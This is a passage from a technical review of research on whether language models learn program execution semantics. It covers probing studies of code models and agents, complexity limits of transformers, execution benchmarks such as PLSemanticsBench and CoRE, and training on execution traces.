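| Conditionals | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Unrolled loops | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

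The model failed in different ways depending on what made a program harder. When the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, resolved cases fell from 42.6 to 12.6 percent and overprocessed cases rose from 25.4 to 47.5 percent. Here the model appears to reach the right answer and then lose it. When function calls went from one level of nesting to three, resolved cases fell from 61.1 to 2.5 percent, and most of the drop was matched by a rise in unresolved cases, where the model often fails to reach a usable answer at all.

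A model can also answer correctly without passing the readiness test. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 17.7 percent of the programs that never passed the test right, compared with 10 percent for guessing among digits. On value tracking, it got 41.1 percent right among such programs whose answer the probe could read. The model may have retrieved the answer from the program text in its last layers, which context-stripped decoding is designed to prevent. This resembles the retrieval strategy that other researchers found for exchanged objects, where a model works out the current value only when asked for it.

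### Testing the outcomes by intervention

Chen and colleagues tested whether their categories predict what happens when they change the model's hidden states. All these tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

The first test moved hidden states into a neutral prompt and let the model output any token, without correcting the scores. States from before the readiness point produced the right answer 3 to 18 percent of the time, depending on the program type and layer, compared with 20 to 44 percent for states from the readiness point itself. The increase supports the idea that something changes there. Yet most "ready" states still failed to produce the answer under this slightly different test, so whether a state counts as ready depends a good deal on the test used.

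For overprocessed cases, Chen and colleagues took the hidden state from the readiness point and blended it into the state two layers later, at a weight of 30 percent. This corrected 47.8 percent of the wrong answers on average. When they applied the same blend to cases that had been right, 60 to 96 percent stayed right, and up to 40 percent of correct arithmetic answers became wrong. They chose the layer to copy from by checking where the correct answer was readable, which requires knowing the answer. The result shows that many of these runs contained a usable answer, but not that the model could have identified it as correct.

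A similar intervention on unresolved cases took the first state from which the probe could read the answer and blended it into one of the last few layers. This corrected 22 to 38 percent of the unresolved cases, while 84 to 100 percent of the resolved cases stayed correct. So for some programs, the early state contained information that the model could use, not just the probe. Most unresolved cases stayed wrong, which would be expected if the probe was often reading something less than the computed answer.

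### The same computation with and without a loop

Loops and unrolled loops provide a direct test of whether a model responds to what a program does or to how it is written. Both of these functions return 5:

```
def step(n, a, b):              def step():
    for i in range(n):              a = 3
        a, b = b, a + 1             b = 4
    return a                        a, b = b, a + 1
                                    a, b = b, a + 1
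result = step(4, 3, 4)              a, b = b, a + 1
                                    a, b = b, a + 1
                                    return a

                                result = step()
```

In both cases, the pair (`a`, `b`) goes through (3, 4), (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6). An interpreter that followed the formal semantics would perform the same four updates. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B resolved 35.5 percent of loops but 28.0 percent of the unrolled versions, although the unrolled version might seem easier because each update has its own line of text, as every Karel command does. The difference was largest when each update changed two variables.

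The answer became available at similar depths in both versions, but the unrolled version more often failed to reach readiness. To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared 107 matched pairs of two-variable programs. The correct answer's score was about the same in both versions up to layer 21, then rose faster for the loop, with the largest gap at layer 26. Most of the loop's advantage came from the feed-forward parts of the late layers.

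They then copied feed-forward outputs from the loop's run into the run on its unrolled twin:

| What they copied | Score gap closed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward outputs, layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 18.6% |
| Feed-forward output, layer 26 only | 59.8% | 1.4% |
| Attention output, layer 26 | 10.9% | 0% |
| Feed-forward output, layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0% |

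The control with an unrelated program used a single layer, so the fair comparison is between 59.8 and 29.5 percent, not 82.6 and 29.5. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the two versions have the same answer. The loop's late feed-forward outputs may contain that answer in nearly finished form, so copying them would raise the score however the model had obtained it. The experiment shows where the model writes the answer, but not which part carries out the updates.

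The behavioral difference is the more important finding. If one mechanism applied the same assignment rule everywhere, unrolling the loop should make little difference. Either the model has more trouble telling repeated lines apart, or it has learned something about loops, such as a common pattern in their results, that it cannot apply to the unrolled text.

### What more code in training changes

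Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-Coder with general Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The two differ mainly in specialized training on code, and neither had instruction tuning. The code models generally resolved more programs, especially those with loops and function calls, but improved less on value tracking. Larger code models also did better. The share of programs whose answer the probe never found fell from 10.1 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.4 percent at 14 billion.

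This is useful evidence about pretraining because the gains were largest where a program transforms values and smaller where it only passes them along. A better ability to find digits in the text would have helped with value tracking too, although there was less room for improvement there. The comparison does not show which part of the code data produced the gains. It may have been ordinary programs or text that describes how programs run.

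These measurements cover only the final answer, a single digit, so they do not show whether the model represented (4, 4) or (4, 5) before answering 5, as the trace definition of meaning would require.

### Probing agents at work on real software

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. It works on a repository too large to fit into one prompt, so nobody can label its hidden states with complete program states. Silva and colleagues instead looked in those hidden states for four yes-or-no properties of the current version of the program: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it breaks a test that used to pass.

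Silva and colleagues ran two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. They describe both models as trained to act as coding agents, and they point out that code models often learn from test results and execution traces in post-training. The probe results therefore can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone.

Silva and colleagues collected 22,714 trajectories, each recording one of up to ten attempts at a task. A typical trajectory had 52 steps and only two edits. They saved the hidden state at every fifth token that the model wrote and trained linear probes on five layers. They labeled each state by running the program as it stood after the latest edit.

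They report the results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen state where the property holds than to one where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows the best layer for each property.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
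| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a passing test | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored about 0.5. No task appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes could not succeed by memorizing the outcomes of particular tasks. Probes that predict whether all tests pass also transferred from one benchmark to the other, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.78 at the best layer.

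### What else could produce these scores

Those checks show that the hidden states contain information related to the labels, but that information may not be about what the program does, because several simpler signals would pass the same checks.

Whether the agent has edited anything yet is one such signal. Tasks on these benchmarks begin with a program that fails some of its tests, so the label for passing all tests is "no" until the first edit. The labels for failing fewer tests and for breaking a test are "no" until then by definition. Suppose that half of all trajectories end in success and that each makes one edit, halfway through. A probe that detected only whether the edit had happened would score every passing state above the two thirds of failing states that come before the edit, and it would tie with the remaining third. Its AUC would be

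$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.83.$$

Real trajectories are less regular than this example, so the match with the reported figure is a coincidence. But the example shows that a probe can reach an AUC of 0.83 with no information about whether the edit was good.

A probe could also be detecting visible test output. Agents run tests as they work, and later hidden states can encode the results, including a report that every test passed. The agent's tests may differ from the benchmark's, but the results will often agree. Labels also stay the same until the next edit, so a single report can help the probe at many later steps.

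Task difficulty could also matter. If a model encodes that a bug is small and in a familiar library, a probe can use that to predict success. Keeping training and test tasks separate doesn't prevent this, because the same signs of difficulty can appear in new tasks and in another benchmark. Silva and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes predicted, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer a question correctly.

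The scores by layer suggest that surface cues explain the probes' scores for some properties better than for others. For Laguna on SWE-Bench-Pro, the probe for whether a program parses or compiles had an AUC of 0.76 after the first layer and never exceeded 0.78. One layer is unlikely to check the syntax of a repository, but it can easily identify the programming language, and this benchmark covers several. For passing all tests, Qwen's AUC on the same benchmark rose from 0.66 at the first layer to 0.83 in the middle layers, so information that takes many layers to compute adds to that score. This information could be an assessment of the code, or a summary of the attempt's progress and test results so far.

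With up to ten attempts at each task, researchers could check whether a probe distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, at the same stage and before any tests have run. If it did, neither task difficulty nor test output could explain the result. Silva and colleagues' published controls do not include this comparison.

### Twenty-five steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the label that would apply $k$ steps later. They call how far ahead these predictions work the agent's "latent programming horizon". For Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether all tests would pass was about 0.77 on SWE-Bench-Verified and 0.82 on SWE-Bench-Pro at $k = 0$. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, then leveled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 up to 50 steps. They conclude that agents represent the outcomes of edits up to about 25 steps before making them.

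Most steps change nothing, so a probe can often predict the future label by reading the current one. If two edits are placed at random in a trajectory of 52 steps, the chance that neither falls within the next five steps is about $(47/52)^2$, or 82 percent, and in those cases the two labels are the same. Over 25 steps, the chance falls to about 27 percent. Even a probe that reads only the current label should therefore have an AUC that starts high and declines as $k$ grows.

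Task difficulty is a plausible explanation for the results at longer range. Silva and colleagues left out the last 50 steps of each trajectory so that they could use the same states for every value of $k$. A Laguna trajectory of typical length, about 55 steps, therefore contributed only its first few steps, when the agent had probably just begun to read the code. Predicting the label 50 steps later then means predicting how the attempt will end. A rough estimate of the task's difficulty would give slightly better predictions than chance at any distance, which fits the flat end of the curve.

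The agent study compares its predictions with chance. A baseline that repeats the true current state, like the one in the Karel study, would be much harder to beat and a fairer test. The results are compatible with planning, but they would look much the same if the hidden states encoded only the current program's status and the difficulty of the task. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the agents use any of this information to choose their next action.

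### Rewarding a model for tracking variables

Post-training can target program states directly. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CODERL+*, started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning, and trained it further in two ways. The standard method, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to a problem and rewards those that pass the tests. CodeRL+ adds a second task built from the solutions that fail. The model receives one of its own faulty programs with an input and has to give the final value of each variable. If the program has variables $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the reward is the share it gets right:

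$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{v}_k = v_k],$$

where $\hat{v}_k$ is the model's answer, $v_k$ is the value from running the program, and each term is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

Training models only with rewards for passing tests did little to improve their ability to trace a program. Their score rose by only 4 percent on a task that required inferring the final value of each variable. A program can fail for many reasons, and a pass-or-fail result does not show which variable was wrong.

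Jiang and colleagues then probed the starting model, the version trained with GRPO and the version trained with CodeRL+. They used linear probes to predict each variable's run-time values from the hidden states at the variable's name in code for HumanEval problems. The probes made smaller errors on the CodeRL+ model than on the other two at every layer, and the difference was greatest in the middle layers.

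So rewarding a model for stating variable values also makes those values easier to read from it while it writes code, which is a different task from the one rewarded. The starting model's pretraining and instruction tuning had therefore left room for improvement, but they may still have taught it something about run-time values. The comparison can't rule that out, because it measures differences between models and has no control with alternative semantics. If each model was probed on its own solutions, some of the difference could also come from the programs, as it did when the Karel model wrote nothing but `pickMarker`.

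The outputs improved along with the probe scores. On a benchmark for predicting what a function returns, accuracy rose from 60.8 percent to 66.0 with GRPO and 85.0 with CodeRL+. Average accuracy at writing programs rose less, from 57.8 percent to 60.9 with GRPO and 63.7 with CodeRL+. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the model only for predicting inputs and outputs, and not the other variables, it did worse on all these tasks. This suggests that predicting the values inside a program helped the model beyond the extra practice at predicting results. However, the additional variables may have helped simply by giving the model more feedback on each program.

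## Where models fail to execute programs

An interpreter runs long programs as reliably as short ones, and the layout of the code doesn't affect the result. Language models are less reliable, and their mistakes are evidence of what they have learned. If a model applies the right rules but can take only a limited number of steps, it should do well on short programs and fail on long ones. If it depends on code looking familiar, rewriting even a short program without changing its behavior should cause errors.

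### A fixed number of layers

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, however long the program is. If a 12-layer model used each layer to compute the state after one more command, it would run out of layers after twelve commands. It could then continue only by writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back, since each new token starts another pass through the layers.

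In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This limit applies to any method, not just executing one command per layer. TC⁰ contains the problems that networks of logic gates can solve when the longest path from input to output has a fixed length, regardless of input size. The number of gates may grow polynomially with input length, and a gate can check whether at least a given number of its inputs are on.

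The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and that the model computes with about $\log n$ bits of precision on an input of $n$ tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers suitable for training at massive scale, and they expect similar limits for any equally parallel architecture.

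Some very simple programs probably lie beyond this limit. Consider programs made up entirely of lines like this one, which shuffles the values of five variables:

```
a, b, c, d, e = b, a, c, e, d
```

Barrington showed in 1986 that finding the final values after any number of such shuffles is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer that meets the theorem's assumptions can trace all these programs in one pass, even though the programs have no loops, branches or arithmetic.

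The theorem concerns programs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out a model that traces every program of up to a thousand lines. It also allows many kinds of state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems by the algebra of their operations. If every command sets `x` to a constant, only the most recent command matters. Tracking a Karel robot's heading requires only a running count of its turns. Constant-depth circuits can solve both of these problems, but they probably can't solve the five-variable shuffle. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a transformer must miscount turns in a long Karel program.

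### Composing commands in pairs

A model can use fewer layers by combining commands before applying them to a state. For example, a program might shuffle the values of `a`, `b` and `c` eight times. The number 213 can represent the line `a, b, c = b, a, c`, which gives `a` the old second value, `b` the old first value and `c` the old third value.

In the first round, the model combines neighboring commands. For example, 213 followed by 132 turns the values (A, B, C) into (B, A, C) and then into (B, C, A), which is what the single command 231 would do. The other pairs combine in the same way, and two more rounds leave just one command:

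| Round | Commands |
|---|---|
| Start | 213, 132, 231, 213, 321, 312, 132, 231 |
| 1 | 231, 321, 132, 321 |
| 2 | 132, 231 |
| 3 | 321 |

The result swaps the first and third values, so (3, −7, 0) becomes (0, −7, 3). Running the eight commands in order gives the same answer. Doubling the length of the program adds only one round, so a thousand commands need ten rounds.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers can use this method to simulate $T$ steps of any system with a finite set of states. Its attention heads select the pairs and its feed-forward parts combine them. This does not contradict the TC⁰ result, because the number of layers grows with program length, though very slowly.

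A combined command has to cover every state it might apply to, which requires a wide network. On one fixed map, a Karel robot has up to 64 squares and four headings, or 256 states. For that many states, Liu and colleagues' construction would need vectors of $2|Q| + 2 = 514$ numbers and a feed-forward width of $|Q|^2 + |Q| = 65{,}792$. The map also changes from one Karel example to the next, and `move` has a different effect on each map, so the construction does not carry over directly. But it shows that ten commands need not take ten layers, because four rounds would be enough.

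The same method can produce the state after every command, not only the last. Let $h_{t,\ell}$ be the combined command stored at position $t$ after $\ell$ rounds. The rule, with the left-hand command applied first, is

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1}.$$

At the eighth position, the first round covers commands 7 and 8, the second adds 5 and 6, and the third adds 1 to 4. Each position ends up with the combined effect of all the commands so far. A probe could then recover a complete program trace from a model that never computed any state from the previous one. Jin and Rinard's probes, which average over the layers, could not distinguish such a model from one that executes commands in order.

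### The algorithms that trained models learn

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* tests which of these methods models use. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on a million sequences of 100 shuffles of either three or five objects. Most of the experiments started from the pretrained Pythia-160M. The researchers labeled every shuffle in the training data with the correct resulting state, so these models received far more help than the Karel model did.

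Each method would produce a different pattern across the layers. If a model executes one command per layer, a probe at layer $\ell$ should be able to read the states after the first $\ell$ commands. If it combines commands in pairs, the probe should reach about $2^\ell$ commands. Probing and activation patching both showed the second pattern, with no sign of step-by-step execution. Pythia-160M has only 12 layers, so it could not have handled 100 shuffles at one per layer, and the results also match combining them in pairs.

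Some models also used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. Counting the odd shuffles gives the parity of the final arrangement, which rules out half of the possible answers. These models computed the parity in their early layers, using attention heads that focus on the odd shuffles, and then worked out the rest with a method like the pairwise one.

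Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length, but much less accurate on longer ones. In the models that used parity, the parity of the answer stayed correct at lengths where the full arrangement was already wrong, so those wrong answers still reflect part of a real calculation. The models that used only the pairwise method were generally more accurate on longer sequences.

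Which method a model learned could depend on something as minor as the order of its training data. It also depended on earlier training. Pythia models that started from random parameters tended to use parity, while pretrained ones tended not to. New models that were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents with a topic structure all went on to learn the pairwise method, but training first on random documents did not have this effect.

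Each method should produce its own pattern, but finding that pattern doesn't prove that a model uses the method, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the results suggest that the contrast between an interpreter and a set of shortcuts is too simple. A model that combines two shuffles correctly is applying the language's rules, even if it does so in an unusual order and only up to a certain length. Wu and colleagues' variable-binding model may have used a similar method on its longest chains.

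### New meanings for familiar symbols

Changing the rules of a language tests whether a model can separate what a symbol does from how programmers normally use it. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* does this with the benchmark PLSemanticsBench. The model receives a program in a small version of C and formal rules for executing it, and must give the final value of every variable.

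In one version of the test, the rules swap the meanings of familiar operators. `+` subtracts, `-` adds and `<` means "greater than", so `x + y` is 3 when `x` is 5 and `y` is 2. In another version, letters from the Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. Models will rarely have encountered these letters, so they have to rely on the supplied rules.

All eleven models had post-training. The table shows the percentage of final states that six of them got right on 162 programs adapted by hand from solutions to coding problems. The rules were written as small-step operational semantics. For the Llama score, the model was prompted to reason step by step.

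| Model | No rules supplied | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most of the models matched formal rules to plain-language descriptions almost perfectly in a multiple-choice test, including rules whose meanings had been swapped.

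The low scores in the fourth column are better evidence of a strong prior for ordinary C than of an inability to execute programs. QwQ 32B got 86 percent of the programs right with unfamiliar letters, so it could apply the supplied rules when the symbols had no established meaning. An ordinary C compiler would also fail the exchanged version, because it has the usual meaning of `+` built in and ignores rules supplied with the program. A model with a perfect internal interpreter for C might fail for the same reason.

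The test therefore also can't show whether a model executes ordinary C or only recognizes common patterns in it, because either kind of model would give the usual answer when the rules call for an unusual one. Success is more informative. Gemini-2.5-pro's score of 98 percent shows that at least one model can set the usual meanings aside, though its post-training may have taught it to follow instructions so closely.

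How the rules are presented also matters. QwQ 32B scored 7 percent with the exchanged rules in the first notation, but 71 percent when the same programs and new meanings were presented in K, a notation with fewer and broader rules. Its failures in the first notation therefore weren't due to a complete inability to override the meaning of `+`.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), a follow-up that asks only for a program's exit code, found the opposite order of difficulty. On human-written programs, the median drop was 19 percentage points for exchanged meanings and 32 for unfamiliar letters. Because an exit code is a single number, it may be the same under both sets of rules more often than a full final state is, which would hide some failures in the exchanged version. Whatever the reason, the difference between the two conditions is not a stable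 measure of how strongly a model defaults to the usual meanings.

PLSemanticsBench provides clearer evidence that models get worse at execution when the rules stay the same and the programs get larger. Under the usual semantics, Gemini-2.5-pro got 94 percent of final states right on programs that a language model had translated from competition solutions, but only 69 percent on programs from a random generator. GPT-5-mini fell from 95 to 55 percent. The two sets take a similar number of steps to run, with median traces of 180 and 190 steps, and differ mainly in their text. The random programs have a median of 794 lines, compared with 106 for the translated ones, and have much deeper nesting and far more dependencies between variables. An ordinary interpreter ignores lines that it never reaches, but the models were apparently much worse at following the execution past them.

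### Correct outputs and wrong intermediate states

Most execution benchmarks check only the final answer. CRUXEval, the best known, has 800 short Python functions and uses only one version of each. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses several versions of each program and adds questions about what happens while it runs. A typical question is what value a particular line assigns on the second pass through a loop. The benchmark has 60 problems and 255 solutions written by language models, all of which pass the tests.

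Gao and colleagues tested eight leading models of 2025, all of which had post-training. Their successors may do better. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each model predicted every output of every version correctly, and the percentage of intermediate questions it got right. A "direct" prompt is a request for an answer, while a "reasoning" prompt also includes an instruction to work step by step.

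| Model | Outputs, direct | Intermediate, direct | Outputs, reasoning | Intermediate, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 64.9 |
| o3 | 83.5 | 9.7 | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8 | 27.7 | 51.7 | 64.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1 | 61.9 | 56.0 | 63.0 |

Gao and colleagues call the pattern in GPT-5's direct scores "superficial execution". They conclude that models often reach the right output through shortcuts and make up the intermediate states.

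The scores are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The model answers the intermediate questions in separate prompts, so a wrong answer doesn't reveal which states it computed when it predicted the output. Asking GPT-5 to reason raised its score on the intermediate questions from 19.0 to 64.9 percent and hardly changed its outputs, so it could work out many of the states it got wrong in the direct test. Claude 3.7 showed the reverse pattern under direct prompts. It answered many intermediate questions correctly but got every output right on few problems.

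The reasoning scores are also suspiciously similar. Seven of the eight models answered between 63 and 68 percent of the intermediate questions correctly, although their output scores ranged from 34 to 88 percent. Language models wrote the questions and human experts checked them. If some questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, that would cap every model's score at about the same level.

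PLSemanticsBench shows a similar gap in a stricter test, in which the model has to write out every rule it applies and every state it passes through. Under the usual small-step rules, Gemini-2.5-pro produced a completely correct trace for 32 percent of the human-written programs, though it predicted the final state correctly for 99 percent. No other model exceeded 17 percent on traces in that notation. But the median program takes 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 36 percent of traces of that length. The low scores show that these models cannot yet replace an interpreter, but they may still get most individual steps right.

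*CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) introduces TraceEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can predict the log of a running program of up to 300 lines in one of 14 programming languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced only 5.6 percent of the logs exactly. By the same arithmetic, a model that got 97 percent of lines right would reproduce a 100-line log about 5 percent of the time. Gupta and colleagues also chose difficult tasks. After excluding those on which three smaller models had all almost completely failed, they kept the 75 in each language on which those models had done worst.

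Models can also do well with long executions. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete path through a program, including the outcome of every branch, and asked for an input that would make the program follow it exactly. The paths averaged 233 statements, 103 of them branches or loops. The best models succeeded on more than 65 percent of the paths, which is hard to do by considering only the general appearance of the code. However, Wang and colleagues made the paths by running the example inputs from public LeetCode problems, so a model that recognized a problem might have remembered a suitable input.

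### Programs that differ only in their text

An interpreter gives the same answer for two programs that always return the same output, even if their traces differ. GPT-5 averaged 95.4 percent accuracy across the versions in CoRE but got every version right for only 84.6 percent of problems. That gap could arise without any sensitivity to style. A model that predicted each of four versions correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right 81 percent of the time.

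Comparing the model that wrote each program with the model that had to execute it gives better evidence. Models usually did best on code from their own family, and OpenAI's models scored 98.2 percent on code written by OpenAI models. If the only difference were that some families wrote easier programs, every model should have done best on those programs. The pattern suggests that a familiar style helps a model predict what a program does.

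*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) changed the style of Java programs with four kinds of obfuscation, which make code harder to read, and kept only the versions that behaved like the original in tests. Models predicted the outputs of the obfuscated programs less accurately. This fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without instruction tuning, did worse when they unrolled a loop into separate lines.

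These results are evidence against the models applying one mechanism equally well to all code. The models could still be applying the rules but relying on the text to find the right variable, line or branch. Obfuscation could disrupt that search even if the models still applied the rule for each operation correctly.

### Training on written traces

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by putting program states in the training text. Code World Model (CWM), which Meta released in 2025, learned from records of running Python programs. Each record alternates between the line about to run and the values of the variables. For the three-line swap program, the record would show `z` becoming 3, then `x` becoming −7, then `y` becoming 3, with two dots for each variable that stays the same. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the tokens include the program states. CWM was also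 trained with reinforcement learning, so its results do not come from next-token prediction alone.

When a model writes down the program's state after each line, it only has to read the previous state from the text, apply one line and write the result in each step. It no longer has to execute the whole program in a fixed number of layers, so the limit on a single pass matters much less.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined where CWM still fails. The model correctly predicted 85.0 percent of outputs on CRUXEval and 91.4 percent on a test made from HumanEval, another set of Python problems. Some failures, including nearly half of those on the HumanEval test, occurred because the trace exceeded the 8,000-token limit.

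Most of the remaining errors involved strings of characters. Strings made up 46 percent of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73 percent of the wrong answers. To separate the data type from the structure of the program, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. CWM got all 70 programs right when five functions operated on numbers, lists or other types that were not strings. Its accuracy on nested string functions was much lower:

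| String functions nested | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 25% |

CWM applied these string functions correctly 95.3 percent of the time when each appeared alone. If the errors were independent, it would have got 79 percent of the five-function programs right. It did worse, so something about the intermediate strings must have made later steps harder.

Rahmani attributes the errors to the tokenizer. The characters `-.` form one token when they appear alone, but that token does not occur in the tokenized form of `a-.-.b`. A model asked to split the second string at `-.` therefore cannot find the separator by matching tokens. Each string operation can rearrange the tokens again. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not compare CWM with a model that reads individual characters. If it is correct, a model can learn the rule for an operation and still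 fail to identify the characters in the data.

Rahmani also tested CWM on shuffles of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed on programs longer than 64 lines, usually after it copied the next line of the program incorrectly. That mistake made every later state wrong. When the software supplied the correct line at each step, CWM still had the right state after 128 lines in 90 percent of cases, which implies an error rate of less than 0.1 percent per line.

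Rahmani concludes that CWM updates states reliably and fails mainly at generating actions. The experiment supports this, but choosing the next line is also part of execution, and the current position in the program is part of its state. CWM had learned the rule for shuffling variables much better than it had learned to track its position in a long text.

Post-training on execution traces can also improve models first trained on ordinary code. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models on plain-English explanations made from execution records. CRUXEval accuracy rose from 37.5 to 68.0 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 48.5 to 75.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version. The comparison models had the same reasoning data without the execution explanations. Direct training on execution therefore taught the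 models much that their existing training had not.

### Why recurrent models learn from printed states

Some architectures need the text to reveal the program's state more often than others do. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models only to predict the next token in logs of Python sessions that shuffle five variables and print some of their values every few lines. To predict a printed value, a model has to account for all the shuffles since the last time the log revealed that value.

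Siems and colleagues first trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained transformer, on these logs. On simple swaps, its accuracy fell as the printed values became less frequent. Neither this model nor a transformer that started from random parameters learned the task for shuffles that could rearrange all five variables at once.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) succeeded. It keeps a table of numbers, $H$, and updates it at every token, so the number of updates grows with the program. In a linear RNN, the update is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition:

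$$H_i = A(x_i)H_{i-1} + B(x_i).$$

The model in this experiment, DeltaNet, uses $A = I - \beta k k^\top$, where $k$ is a vector of length one and training determines how $k$ and $\beta$ depend on the token. For two variables, let $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$\beta = 2 \text{ gives } A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta = 1 \text{ gives } A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

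The first matrix swaps two values. The second replaces both with their average, so they can no longer be told apart. The original DeltaNet limits $\beta$ to at most 1, so it cannot make the swap in this way. Siems and colleagues found that a version with $\beta$ up to 2 learned the task in all five training runs and kept working on longer programs that printed less often, while the original version did not.

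They also traced this to one head in layer 12 of the successful model, which consistently set $\beta$ to about 2. Restricting that head's range made the predictions much worse, while restricting any other head in the layer made no difference. This is causal evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce a component that tracks program states, and that the model uses it.

When a model predicts what a real program will do, it often lacks information that these logs provide. For example, a branch may depend on a random number or an outside service, so the model has to track several possible states and their probabilities. Siems and colleagues show that linear RNNs can do badly at this because the numbers that represent the possibilities can shrink exponentially.

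None of this settles whether a model can learn semantics from text that omits the intermediate states. When a trace contains the state after every line, a model must predict what each line does in order to predict the next token, so it is trained directly on each step. Gupta and colleagues write that next-token prediction teaches syntax but not semantics, yet the remedy they offer, training on execution traces, also uses next-token prediction, only on text that includes more information about what the program does.

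The experiment with printed values comes closer to the original question, because the model must work out the states between printed values. But some of its training logs showed values after every line, and the model that succeeded was not a transformer. The Karel experiment used a transformer whose training text never showed the effect of any single command.
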